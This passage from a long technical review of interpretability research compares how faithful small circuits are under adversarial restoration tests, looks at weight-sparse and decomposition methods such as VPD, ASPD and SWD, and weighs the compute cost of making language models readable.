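|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
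| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Neuron 3 always equals twice neuron 4, so their contributions cancel. The larger network has 12 nonzero weights, compared with 6 in the smaller one. It is also more misleading, because when both inputs are on, neuron 3 is the most active neuron in the layer but has no net effect on the output.

Training with either of the penalties on large weights could remove the extra pair, because the pair adds to the penalty without lowering the loss. But no penalty could reduce the layer to one neuron without changing the function, since no single weighted sum is higher for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) than for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). A network of this kind therefore needs the second neuron for this task, but it doesn't need neurons 3 and 4. The earlier example with the rotated matrices also had one function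 and two encodings, one of them harder to read.

Complexity that comes from the task is harder to separate from complexity that comes from the weights in a real model. Superposition makes the weights harder to read, but a network without it might have to be much larger to perform as well. If so, the extra complexity is avoidable only for someone who has the resources for the larger network.

The shortest encoding may not be the most readable either. A compressed file of a novel is smaller than the novel, but nobody can read it. Wyeth points out that anything compressed as far as possible looks like noise, and expects that even a short, elegant learning algorithm would eventually turn into something like that as it learned. A readable encoding may need extra length for clear divisions and repeated patterns.

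Readability also depends on how a model organises its content. If a large team of programmers wrote a chatbot by hand in ordinary code, with a chess engine for chess, an algebra package for equations and a list of facts for everything else, the code would be far too long for anyone to read in full. But someone could find out where the chatbot would say penguins live by looking up one line. If they changed "Antarctica" to "Canada" in that line, the chatbot's poems would place penguins in Canada too. Nobody has built such a program, and perhaps nobody could, but the example shows that some questions about a model could be easy to answer even if it held a large amount of content.

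### What each side has to show

1a3orn's conclusion holds only if a good language model must know a lot and nearly all of the difficulty of reading it is unavoidable, so that even the best encoding would be almost as hard to read. Nobody can calculate how simple an equally good model could be, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Researchers can only lower the estimate by finding simpler models that perform equally well. Repeated failures to find one would support 1a3orn's conclusion, but would not prove that none exists.

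The measured differences between sparse and dense models with the same loss show that some of the difficulty of reading weights is avoidable, at least in small models. They don't show how much would be avoidable in a model on the scale of GPT-4, which has to store far more information.

People who want another paradigm need a practical way to produce a more readable system that performs as well as the models it would replace. Arguing that a more readable system could exist, or drawing one with meaningful labels on its parts, isn't enough. If they accept that the system's knowledge will be too extensive to read, they also have to show that the part people most need to check, such as its goals, is separate from the rest and readable on its own. Neither Yudkowsky's list nor Soares's statement presents a system that meets these conditions.

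## Whether a short explanation is a true one

Small sparse models have smaller circuits than dense models with the same loss, which is the best evidence that some of the difficulty of reading weights is avoidable. It counts as evidence only if the circuits are faithful, meaning that they describe the computation the network performs, and a circuit can give the right answer without being faithful.

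### How a small circuit can be right by accident

To find a circuit, researchers usually keep a few parts of a network, switch off the others and check the output. Some of the parts they switch off do nothing on the input being tested. Others push the output towards a different answer, so switching them off makes it easier for the circuit to produce the original answer.

Suppose three parts of a model affect its choice between "her" and "his". Part A raises the score of "her" relative to "his" by 2.1, part B lowers it by 6, and part C raises it by 4.3.

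| Parts running | Lead of "her" over "his" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (the whole model) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| A and B | −3.9 | 0.02 |
| A and C | 6.4 | 0.998 |

B and C are the strongest parts of the model, but their effects largely cancel, so someone who compared only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that A makes the prediction and that the other parts don't matter. A does better alone than the whole model does because B and C together count slightly against "her".

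Researchers choose the parts to keep using a search procedure that favours high scores and short lists. Such accidents might be rare if they chose at random. But if 500 components are active on a prompt, there are about 21 trillion ways to keep six, and the search will tend to find a set that works because of what it leaves out.

One way to detect this is to restore some of the components that the explanation leaves out. If they don't matter on this input, restoring any combination of them, in any amounts, should make no difference. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, who developed VPD, test this with its adversary, which looks for the most damaging way to restore those components.

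### The princess and her crown

The clearest example comes from the four-layer language model that VPD decomposed. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of components are active on even a simple prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the ones that matter for this word. They left the components unchanged and learned new importance values to keep as few components as possible while "her" remained likely.

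The lenient version of the search tested the kept components with all the others switched off. The strict version also required them to work when the others were switched back on by random or adversarially chosen amounts.

The lenient search found six components with a simple explanation. Four carry the information that a princess is female: two in the first layer's MLP, which respond to "princess", and two in the last layer's attention, which copy the information to the position of "lost". The other two are in the third layer's MLP, where they respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The strict search kept 150 components.

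| Components kept | Probability of "her", kept components only | With random amounts of the rest | With the adversary's choice of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

With the six components, the adversary could restore only what was irrelevant according to the explanation, yet this eliminated the prediction. Random restoration didn't reveal the problem and even raised the probability. A third search, which used random restoration but no adversary, kept 14 components, and the probability also fell below 0.0005 when the adversary tested that circuit.

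The six components do matter in the complete model. They correspond almost exactly to the strongest links in the two main pathways of the larger circuit, and removing the attention component at the end of the "female" pathway changes the complete model's top prediction to "his". The six also work on a new prompt, "The lady lost". When the researchers ran them at the same positions, "her" again had a probability of 0.895, though this fell to 0.275 when they restored random amounts of the rest of the model. But the six components don't include whatever keeps the model from predicting other words.

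The 150-component circuit does better, but it still falls to 0.443, which the researchers take as a sign that it misses some relevant computation. The adversary was also weak. It took only four steps when it tested the six components, the same number as the adversary that the strict search had trained against.

Both circuits also predict "her" more confidently than the model, which gives it a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as further evidence against the circuits from lenient searches, which often do a task much better than the model. The same objection applies to the larger circuit, which gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when it runs alone. Both searches rewarded a high probability for the correct word, but a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's probability.

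For "The prince lost", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The strict search kept 160 components, and the adversary lowered the probability to 0.383. Of the 150 components in the princess circuit, 95 appeared again at the same positions, including the ones that respond to the verb but not the ones that carry femaleness.

The lenient search again kept six components. Four of them were active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones, which suggested that the model predicts "his" unless something indicates a woman. When the researchers ran only these six components on the princess prompt, the model predicted "his". An unfaithful circuit is poor evidence for this idea, but the complete model also switched to "his" when the researchers removed the component that carries femaleness. Small circuits can therefore suggest good hypotheses, which researchers then need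 to test on the complete model.

### Fourteen components or 158

Relying on a lenient test could mislead a researcher, as the prompt "<u,v" shows. The strict search produced the 158-component graph for closing the angle bracket, while the lenient search kept 14 components. Those 14 predict ">" when they run alone but fail completely against the adversary.

In the complete model, removing the second layer's attention-output components at "v" lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so this layer matters. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same components from the 158-component circuit. When the rest of the circuit ran alone, the probability stayed at about 1.000, which would suggest that the second layer's attention is irrelevant. It fell to 0.021, close to the complete model's 0.015, when the adversary chose which components outside the circuit to restore. This is the best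 support for the adversarial test because it checks the test's result against the complete model. But the adversary may have caused part of the fall, since it can lower the probability even when the circuit is intact.

A part can also be necessary without doing anything specific to the task. In the fourth layer, removing all but one of the circuit's attention-output components lowers the probability only to 0.498. Removing the last one as well essentially destroys the prediction. The researchers think the last component helps set the typical size of the activations that later parts receive, and has no role specific to brackets.

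The larger circuit also led to a successful prediction. Its attention queries didn't seem to depend on the comma before "v", so the researchers wondered whether the model would already predict a closing bracket after "u". The most likely token there was indeed ">", with a probability of 0.119, although the model didn't predict it directly after the comma.

### What happens when the adversary searches longer

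To test the whole decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues had the adversary choose a single set of restorations for 128 texts of 512 tokens each. They then measured how far the altered model's predictions diverged from the original's.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. At a divergence of 0.83, the tokens the original model expects typically lose a little over half their probability, and the altered model still writes text that makes some sense. At 3.84, those tokens are typically 46 times less likely than before. By 160 steps, the predictions are almost unrelated to the original model's. Altering some combinations of components that the decomposition treats as unneeded can therefore ruin the model's predictions.

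Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better methods could make decompositions much more robust, but they don't think complete robustness should be the goal. An adversary with enough freedom can add up the faint effects of many circuits that the model is hardly using, as in the earlier example of a hundred circuits that cancel out. The researchers accept that such circuits are slightly involved in the output, so a description without them is only mostly faithful, but it is far shorter and correctly predicts the model's behaviour in almost every case people care about.

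The researchers suggest setting the standard for robustness by how people will use the decomposition. This means asking which combinations of components people are likely to remove when they study or edit the model, and on which texts. If they are very unlikely to remove a damaging combination, its existence may not matter. The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

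This standard is reasonable for someone who explores a model or makes a small change by hand. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to show that a model can't do something, because rare exceptions matter most in that case. A tool that searched automatically for useful edits might also find the damaging combinations, since it would work much like the adversary.

If the goal is to combine explanations, a more definite requirement might be that restoring the components that explain one text should not disturb the explanation of another. Bushnaq and colleagues propose that a future adversary concentrate on sets of components that matter on other texts in the batch. A decomposition that passed this test would let researchers combine explanations, even though it might still fail against a less restricted adversary.

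The test may also be too strict because VPD's pieces are so small. If two rank-one components belong to one mechanism and offset each other, the adversary can restore one without the other and cause damage that would be impossible if the method treated the mechanism as a single piece. The researchers don't know how often this happens. They would also like to replace the nearly all-or-nothing importance values with a scale, so that the same decomposition could give a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one.

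### The defence of averages

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the problem with lenient searches affects a large share of the research on circuits. It could also affect the circuits that Gao and colleagues found in their weight-sparse models by fixing each node outside the circuit at its average activation.

Gao and colleagues discuss this weakness and compare their method with causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two conditions. If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's activation with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just the average, should not affect performance either. They concede that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. In early trials, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than a test that used only averages.

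They defend using averages. Fixing many nodes at their averages can put the model in a state that never occurs on real text, but they argue that this should hurt performance much more often than help it, so it is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. They also rely on the removal test described earlier, in which the model did badly without the circuit.

Averages can also reveal parts of the model that activation patching, another common method, misses. Activation patching replaces a node's activation with its value on a paired prompt. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never changes the name and overlooks the parts of the model that copy it.

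It is plausible that unusual states usually lower the score, but a search that rewards high scores and small circuits doesn't encounter these states at random. Even if only one in a million improves the score, the search may find it. The removal test doesn't rule this out, because it shows that the model depends on the circuit without showing that the circuit works the same way inside the model.

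### Testing the circuits of sparse models

Drori tested these circuits in February 2026, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Drori trained new weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

Much of the original result held up. On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. In one, an attention head detects whether the first name is male or female and adjusts the score of "him".

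Drori then made up a task that the model had no reason to have learned. After a male name, the correct next word was "is", and after a female name it was "when". The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a typical probability above 95%. The genuine version of the task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so real behaviours are easier for the method to isolate. But because the method also found a small circuit for a nonsense task, it must be partly assembling new circuits from the model's parts, and it could produce a small circuit for a sensible task in the same way.

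One circuit for the genuine task left out an important step that the full model uses to compute its answer. In the full model, an attention head takes information mainly from the name. The circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the value nodes it kept were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. For example, if a name has a value of −3 and five other tokens have values near 0, the average is about −0.5, which still has the right sign.

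Some nodes also had different roles after pruning:

| Task | Node's activation in the circuit | The same node in the complete model |
|---|---|---|
| Two names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Two names | At the last token, depends on whether the first name is male or female | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
| Question mark | Separates questions from other sentences | Doesn't separate them at the last token |

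This happens because a node's activation depends on the rest of the network. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) reports a related effect in GPT-2, which has a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads for predicting which of two people receives an object. Faumi kept all 26 heads but removed 30% of the model's MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. The contributions of the heads that normally promote the right name changed sign, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. A complete list of a circuit's heads therefore doesn't determine what they do.

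Perplexity, which measures the average quality of the model's predictions, didn't reveal the reversal. It was 74.6 with the circuit reversed and 140.1 with attention heads removed at random, so by this measure reversing the circuit looked less damaging.

### Circuits that fail on new prompts

Drori's last main test used prompts such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the right continuation is "her". In every prompt used for pruning, one name was male and the other female. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name, or the one that doesn't match the second. If Mia replaces Leo, the first method still gives "her", but the second gives "him".

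The larger of the two models tested this way was right 89% of the time when the names differed in gender and 81% of the time when they matched, so it must have been using the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender, so someone who looked at only one of these circuits could have confidently predicted the opposite of what the model does.

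Normalisation may explain part of the problem, because the model rescales its residual stream before it calculates the output scores. If the complete model writes 2 units in the direction of the right answer and the whole stream has a length of 10, rescaling the stream to length 1 leaves 0.2 units. A circuit that writes only 0.5 units in that direction, in a stream that already has length 1, keeps all 0.5. The circuit seems more effective than the complete model because little else is left in its stream.

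When Drori held the scaling at the complete model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. In the larger model they also generalised better to prompts with two names of the same gender, but in a smaller model they generalised worse. Drori tuned the pruning separately for each model and suspects that luck in the settings may explain the difference. Fixing the scaling seems a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make circuits faithful.

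*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) applied this precaution to image models that researchers had pruned after training by removing the smallest or least useful weights. It reports that circuits had about a third as many weights as the dense model's when 70% of all weights were removed, and about a ninth as many at 90%. We would expect about the same reductions if pruning had thinned every part of the model equally. In a comparison at equal accuracy with the scaling fixed, the circuits of four pruned models contained slightly more nodes than the dense model's, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes.

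When researchers replaced the removed nodes' activations with values from other images instead of averages, one model's circuits were still larger, but another's no longer differed measurably in size. These models were not sparse during their original training, so the results don't contradict the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues found. But they show that comparisons of circuit size can depend on how researchers remove the nodes outside the circuit.

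### How far the criticism reaches

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but leaves open whether sparse training is promising. It is also unclear how far the results apply to the circuits in the original paper, because the two studies used different models and tasks. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zeros, because this gave much smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

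Gao and colleagues also have evidence that Drori's tests don't address. Their circuit for nested lists predicted specific mistakes, which the unpruned model then made. A circuit that was only an artifact of the search would be unlikely to predict errors on prompts unlike those used to find it. But this result covers one circuit, which the researchers chose because it seemed simple and partly simplified by hand.

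In the discussion that followed, a researcher who had worked on parameter decomposition reported similar problems there. The researcher argued that with enough nodes to choose from, a search can get almost any result by removing important nodes whose effects cancel. To prevent this, the researcher proposed removing random or adversarial selections of nodes instead of all of them, which should also make it unnecessary to fix the scaling.

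Drori had also cited earlier work as a reason for suspicion. In that work, similar searches of models with random weights found subnetworks that performed well on image tasks. One reader compared the finding to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that can learn a task well. The reader argued that finding a usable screw among many random pieces of metal doesn't prove that a screw's shape is uninformative about its purpose. Others pointed out that researchers train the subnetworks in the lottery ticket hypothesis after selecting them, which was not done in the cited work, and the reader conceded the point. The search supplied the ability to do the task in the cited work, so the subnetwork's performance in isolation isn't evidence of what the whole random network was computing.

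Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, because the usual ways of pruning the graphs don't directly optimise the model's final predictions. But this may not hold for all attribution graphs. The princess and bracket graphs came from searches that did optimise the final prediction, and the lenient ones failed.

### What a test of faithfulness needs

A circuit should reproduce the model's own predictions, including its mistakes and its uncertainty. Rewarding only correct answers favours circuits that do better than the model and so don't describe it. A circuit should also keep working when some of the removed parts of the model are restored. An optimiser should choose some of those parts, because random choices missed the problem in the princess example. Checking each node's activations in the complete model would have caught the changes of role that Drori found.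 Running the same search on a nonsense task shows how small a circuit it can produce when there is nothing to find.

Removing the circuit from the model is still useful, but the results need careful interpretation. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose without them, and found that every circuit lacked many of the top 20. But the missing nodes were often active on nearly every input and may only have kept other activations in their normal range, like the fourth-layer component in the bracket example. A short explanation can reasonably group such parts together as background, as long as it is clear that the model depends on them.

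| Explanation | Tests passed | Tests failed or passed only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Six components for "her" | Running alone, random restoration, running alone on "The lady lost" | Adversarial restoration |
| 150 components for "her" | Running alone, random restoration | Adversarial restoration (0.443), matching the model's confidence |
| VPD's whole decomposition | Random restoration, with a moderate rise in loss | Adversarial restoration, with severe failure by 160 steps |
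| Circuits of Gao and colleagues | Running with averages elsewhere, removal from the model, predicting errors (nested lists) | Causal scrubbing |
| Drori's circuits | Running with zeros elsewhere | Nonsense task, same roles in the complete model (several nodes), new prompts (many runs) |

Predicting what the unaltered model will do on unfamiliar inputs is an especially valuable test because it avoids the side effects of removing parts. The circuit for nested lists passed this test, and so did the eigenvectors Pearce and colleagues used to construct a pattern that misled an image classifier. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so researchers also need to test the parts inside the model.

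## Larger models and the price of readability

The decompositions and sparse circuits in these tests come from small models. VPD's language model has 67 million parameters, and Gao and colleagues have not scaled their sparse models past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Commercial models have billions of weights or more. To read a model that large, researchers would have to either decompose an existing one or pay to train a new one whose parts are readable from the start.

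### Training components on one matrix

VPD trains its components on the model's final predictions. In a deep model, the training signal may have to pass back through dozens of layers to reach a matrix. Cao and colleagues shorten this path with activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which trains a matrix's components to reproduce that matrix's output.

ASPD also has a simpler way to decide which components a token needs. VPD uses a large transformer for this, while ASPD uses an encoder like the one in a sparse autoencoder. The encoder converts the residual stream at a token into a list of thousands of numbers, about 32 of them above zero. Each number is the amount of one activation feature, and a decoder rebuilds the stream from these amounts. The same number also switches one rank-one component on or off.

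If x is the matrix's input, and component c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c, ASPD approximates the output Wx as

g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …,

where g_c is 1 if the component's number is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose a component's feature is the mention of a news organisation, and the feature has an amount of 5 at the token "NBC". The component is then on. If v·x is 2, it adds 2u to the output, and it would add the same if the amount were 1. At a token where the feature is absent, it adds nothing, however large v·x is.

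Training minimises both the error in the matrix's output and the error in the rebuilt stream. A matrix can be split in many ways, and minimising the second error favours a split whose components correspond to things the model represents. A more direct method would remove each component in turn and measure the effect on every feature, but with 36,864 components and as many features, that would mean measuring about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step.

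A transcoder trained on a single matrix is a special case of this scheme, in which the direction a unit reads also determines whether the unit is active, and the transcoder doesn't have to reconstruct the stream. ASPD separately learns the direction a unit reads and the switch that determines whether it is active.

### Results in models of up to 8 billion parameters

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They trained each method on 2 billion tokens, then gave a language model the intruder test on 200 components per method. Random guessing would score 20% on this test.

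| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder for the same matrix | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD, ignoring importances up to 0.1 | 53% | 22% | 26% |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's output | 43% | 25% | 24% |

VPD's components score at or near chance in the two larger models, while ASPD's remain fairly recognisable. The transcoder does about as well as ASPD on Qwen-3-8B but much worse on Gemma-2-2B. The three matrices differ in type and depth as well as model size, so comparing them can't show how any method's score changes with scale.

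Cao and colleagues also measured how much the components overlap, because a decomposition could pass the intruder test even if all its components responded to the same thing. They measured overlap as the share of token types that two components have in common. On Gemma-2-2B, the average overlap was 0.03 for ASPD and 0.44 for VPD.

The intruder test also does not measure how a component affects the output. To measure this, the researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each matrix's output and found the feature that each component was estimated to affect most. A language model then compared the texts that activated the component with the texts that activated the feature, and gave 3 points for similar meanings, 2 for uncertain cases and 1 for different meanings. ASPD's pairs scored 1.02 points more than random pairs in GPT-2 small, 0.30 more in Gemma-2-2B and 0.61 more in Qwen-3-8B.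 The margins for VPD's pairs in the same models were 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. The largest possible margin is 2, so in Gemma-2-2B the link between when an ASPD component is active and how it affects the output is real but weak.

### What ASPD leaves out

Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, and their runs may not show how well it can work. They weighted its losses the same way in all three models, and they applied it to one matrix, although its developers had designed it to decompose a whole model at once. They also found that its penalty on active components was often too weak or too strong, and adjusting it automatically didn't help. An overlap of 0.44 suggests that the run on Gemma-2-2B hardly separated the weights, and better settings might fix that.

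Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had similar trouble. When they replaced one GPT-2 matrix with a VPD decomposition, the model's loss fell slowly and levelled off too high for a fair comparison of circuits. A version they trained on the matrix's own output reached the required level. Both teams were promoting a rival method, so their results are weak evidence that VPD can't work in larger models, but they do suggest that it is hard for outsiders to get it working there.

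The larger difference between the methods is that VPD places two requirements on a decomposition that ASPD does not. The components and remainder must sum to the original weights, and removing any combination of inactive components must preserve the output. The researchers tried adding each requirement to the transcoder, using only random removals for the second.

| Transcoder's intruder score | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
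|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| With a penalty if components don't sum to the weights | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| With random removals | 18% | 24% | 22% |

Random removals reduced the scores to about chance. Cao and colleagues left both requirements out of ASPD, but they still think the removals have important benefits, since they should let people edit components independently and prevent one component from splitting into many narrow ones. They don't know whether large models have components that meet this standard.

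ASPD's success therefore doesn't show that VPD's kind of decomposition works in larger models. Because it leaves out the removals, ASPD's training doesn't rule out a decomposition that works like a lookup table. The intruder scores show that people could probably label many of its components, but not that a label covers everything its component does, or that the model could run on the active components alone.

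### A decomposition of all of GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues also used ASPD to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together, with 6,144 components for each matrix and 442,368 in total. On each token, about 32 components are active per matrix, or about 2,304 across all the matrices. VPD used 205 per token for a model with a third as many matrices. ASPD's components contain twelve times as many numbers as the matrices they describe, not counting the encoders.

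To find connections between components, the researchers score a pair by multiplying two quantities. One is the first component's average contribution over all tokens, counted as zero wherever the second component is inactive. The other is the dot product of the direction the first component writes and the direction the second reads. For example, if the second component is active at a quarter of the tokens and the first contributes 4 at each of those, the average is 1, and a dot product of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5. Like an edge in an attribution graph, the score shows that two components are connected but not what function connects them.

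They used these scores on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that GPT-2 uses for this task. In one of these heads, ASPD found a query component active on names and a key component active on tokens that follow names. The scores also linked this head, and another that detects repeated words, to a later head that steers the model away from the repeated name.

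These findings refine the earlier account by identifying particular pieces of the weights inside each head. But the researchers already knew which heads to examine and what to look for, so a model that nobody has studied would be a harder test. Some components were also less specific than the known mechanism. One represents a token that follows any name, but the task requires the token that follows "John". Several others with similar behaviour remain only partly understood.

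### Factors with few connections

Even a component that people can label may read from and write to every dimension of the stream. Yan and colleagues limit these connections too, using Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD). SWD replaces a matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, and limits how many entries in the two can be nonzero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit, which adds up some of the inputs and sends the total to some of the outputs. For example, a 4-by-4 matrix filled with ones has 16 nonzero weights. A single unit that sums the four inputs and sends the total to all four outputs gives the same result with 8.

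The method comes from research on compressing models. Finding the best pair of matrices is intractable, so SWD adjusts A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and keeps only the largest entries each time. It compares the outputs of AB and W on a sample of activations. Yan and colleagues also tried a version without data, which compares the entries of AB and W directly. When they allowed a quarter as many nonzero entries as in W, the version without data matched the weights better, with a relative error of 0.37 against 0.42, but the version with data preserved the model's predictions better. The weights don't show which inputs occur, so a method that relies on them alone uses some of its entries for inputs that never occur.

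For one GPT-2 matrix, SWD needed a few thousand tokens to bring the loss close to the original, while rival methods needed about a million. SWD also worked on one MLP matrix in each of several larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. On tasks such as choosing a pronoun, its circuits needed fewer connections than those of transcoders or the locally trained version of VPD.

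Counting connections favours SWD by design, because a rank-one piece with no zeros in this GPT-2 matrix has 3,840 connections. Yan and colleagues also report that SWD needed fewer units. But its units are sparse only in a relative sense. The paper describes 9,208 units across GPT-2's twelve MLP output matrices, or about 767 per matrix. If a matrix's units together had half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, each unit would have about 1,500 connections, compared with nine in the whole circuit for closing strings.

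The researchers found each circuit by fixing all the units outside it at their average values, which is a lenient test. In the larger models, they also replaced only one matrix, so the rest of the network ran normally and did most of the computation. They examined six units from a circuit that compares years. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax and to named entities. Cao and colleagues consider SWD limited in interpretability, though they didn't include it in their comparison.

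When SWD replaced all 48 matrices in GPT-2 small (queries, keys and values share a matrix), the errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model that Yan and colleagues trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train the sparse model.

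This is a good result for anyone who already has a dense model, but it doesn't show that readable weights are now easy to get. Both models kept about a third of their weights, while the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained keep one in a thousand. After further training, the factors no longer describe GPT-2's own weights.

### Why scattered zeros save so little

Training a sparse model from the start takes the most compute of these approaches. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If a dense model takes a day to train, an equally capable sparse one would take between three months and almost three years on the same hardware.

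When 99.9% of a network's weights are zero and the nonzero ones are scattered, a graphics chip can't skip most of the multiplications by zero, because it does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, tensor cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and all the other circuits together about 60 trillion. A block can have 128 rows and 256 columns, or 32,768 entries, of which about 33 would be nonzero. Almost no block is empty, so the chip can skip few of them, and it has to load and multiply 32,768 entries to use 33.

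The slower circuits can handle each weight separately, but at a sixteenth of the speed, they would have to skip about 94% of the work to match the faster ones. Gao and colleagues found that these circuits were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Some chips have a shortcut for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four, but it can at most double the speed, and the researchers gained less than that.

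Training would still take extra compute and memory even if chips could skip every zero. A weight that is zero now may need to become nonzero at the next step, so the researchers calculate an update for every possible connection. The optimiser also stores running averages for every connection, and keeping only the most important ones made training worse. The models start dense and lose connections gradually, so there are few zeros to skip early in training. Many neurons also stop working during training, which wastes the compute used on them.

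Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce the overhead considerably. They also suggest dividing sparse models into experts, so that only part of the network runs on each token. But they don't expect scattered sparsity ever to be as efficient as dense computation, even on specially designed chips, because a chip needs extra space for wiring that can bring any weight to any multiplier. They conclude that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way.

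### Paying for readable features

The ParityTransformer takes less compute to train because it makes less of the network readable. It gives each MLP layer a short list of features and leaves the matrices dense. Mack and colleagues say that training it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability "at the 1.3B parameter scale", but they measured the two ends of this range in models of different sizes.

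| Cost compared with an ordinary model | 203 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed for a similar loss | 9.4 times (20 billion against 2.1 billion) | 6.7 times (20 billion against 3 billion) |
| Training time per token | 1.47 times | 1.22 times |
| Both together | About 14 times | About 8 times |

The overhead may therefore fall as models grow. Matching the losses exactly within each pair would make the fall steeper, because the larger ParityTransformer did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart and the smaller one slightly worse. But the trend covers only two models, and the ordinary models stopped training after only 2 to 3 billion tokens. Developers train commercial models for far longer, and nobody knows whether the ratio would stay the same with that much training.

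Most of the extra compute is needed only once, to train on the additional text. If the design slows a finished model about as much as it slows training, the larger version would cost only about 22% more to run. Weight-sparse models need more compute every time someone uses them, which matters more for a product with many users.

A model with learned feature directions would need more computing resources than one with calculated directions. At 1.3 billion parameters, adding learned directions made training take 3.15 times as long per token as in an ordinary model. A version with three levels of features ran out of memory, although the researchers didn't try splitting it across several chips.

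### The claim of a fixed cost

Guide Labs trained next-token and diffusion models with and without a concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. It reports that the layer shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount for each type of model, and concludes that the penalty for readability doesn't grow with scale. But an exponent describes how quickly one quantity changes as another grows, so the effect of a fixed shift increases with compute. A shift of 0.02, for example, would change the quantity by about 15% over a thousandfold increase in compute, so the penalty could be small throughout the range tested and still grow beyond it.

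The researchers calculate that the concept layer's share of the parameters would fall from 4% in Steerling-8B to less than 1% in a frontier model. These figures don't include the work of labelling over a trillion tokens of training text, a step ordinary models don't need.

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and compared it with open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs. This suggests that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but it doesn't show how much the layer lowers performance, because the other models also differ in training data and design. The comparison of matching models with and without the layer is better evidence of that effect, although it covers only smaller models. Guide Labs, which promotes interpretable models, made both comparisons.

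### What each price buys

| Approach | Largest model tested | What became readable | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 8 billion parameters (one matrix), GPT-2 small (72 matrices) | Components with recognisable topics | 2 billion tokens of training per decomposition |
| SWD | 27 billion parameters (one matrix), GPT-2 small (48 matrices) | Units with fewer connections, few of them labelled | A few thousand tokens for one GPT-2 matrix, 20.6 million for all 48 |
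| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for a few simple tasks, down to single connections | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, in training and in use |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | The features that enter each MLP layer | About 8 times the training compute |
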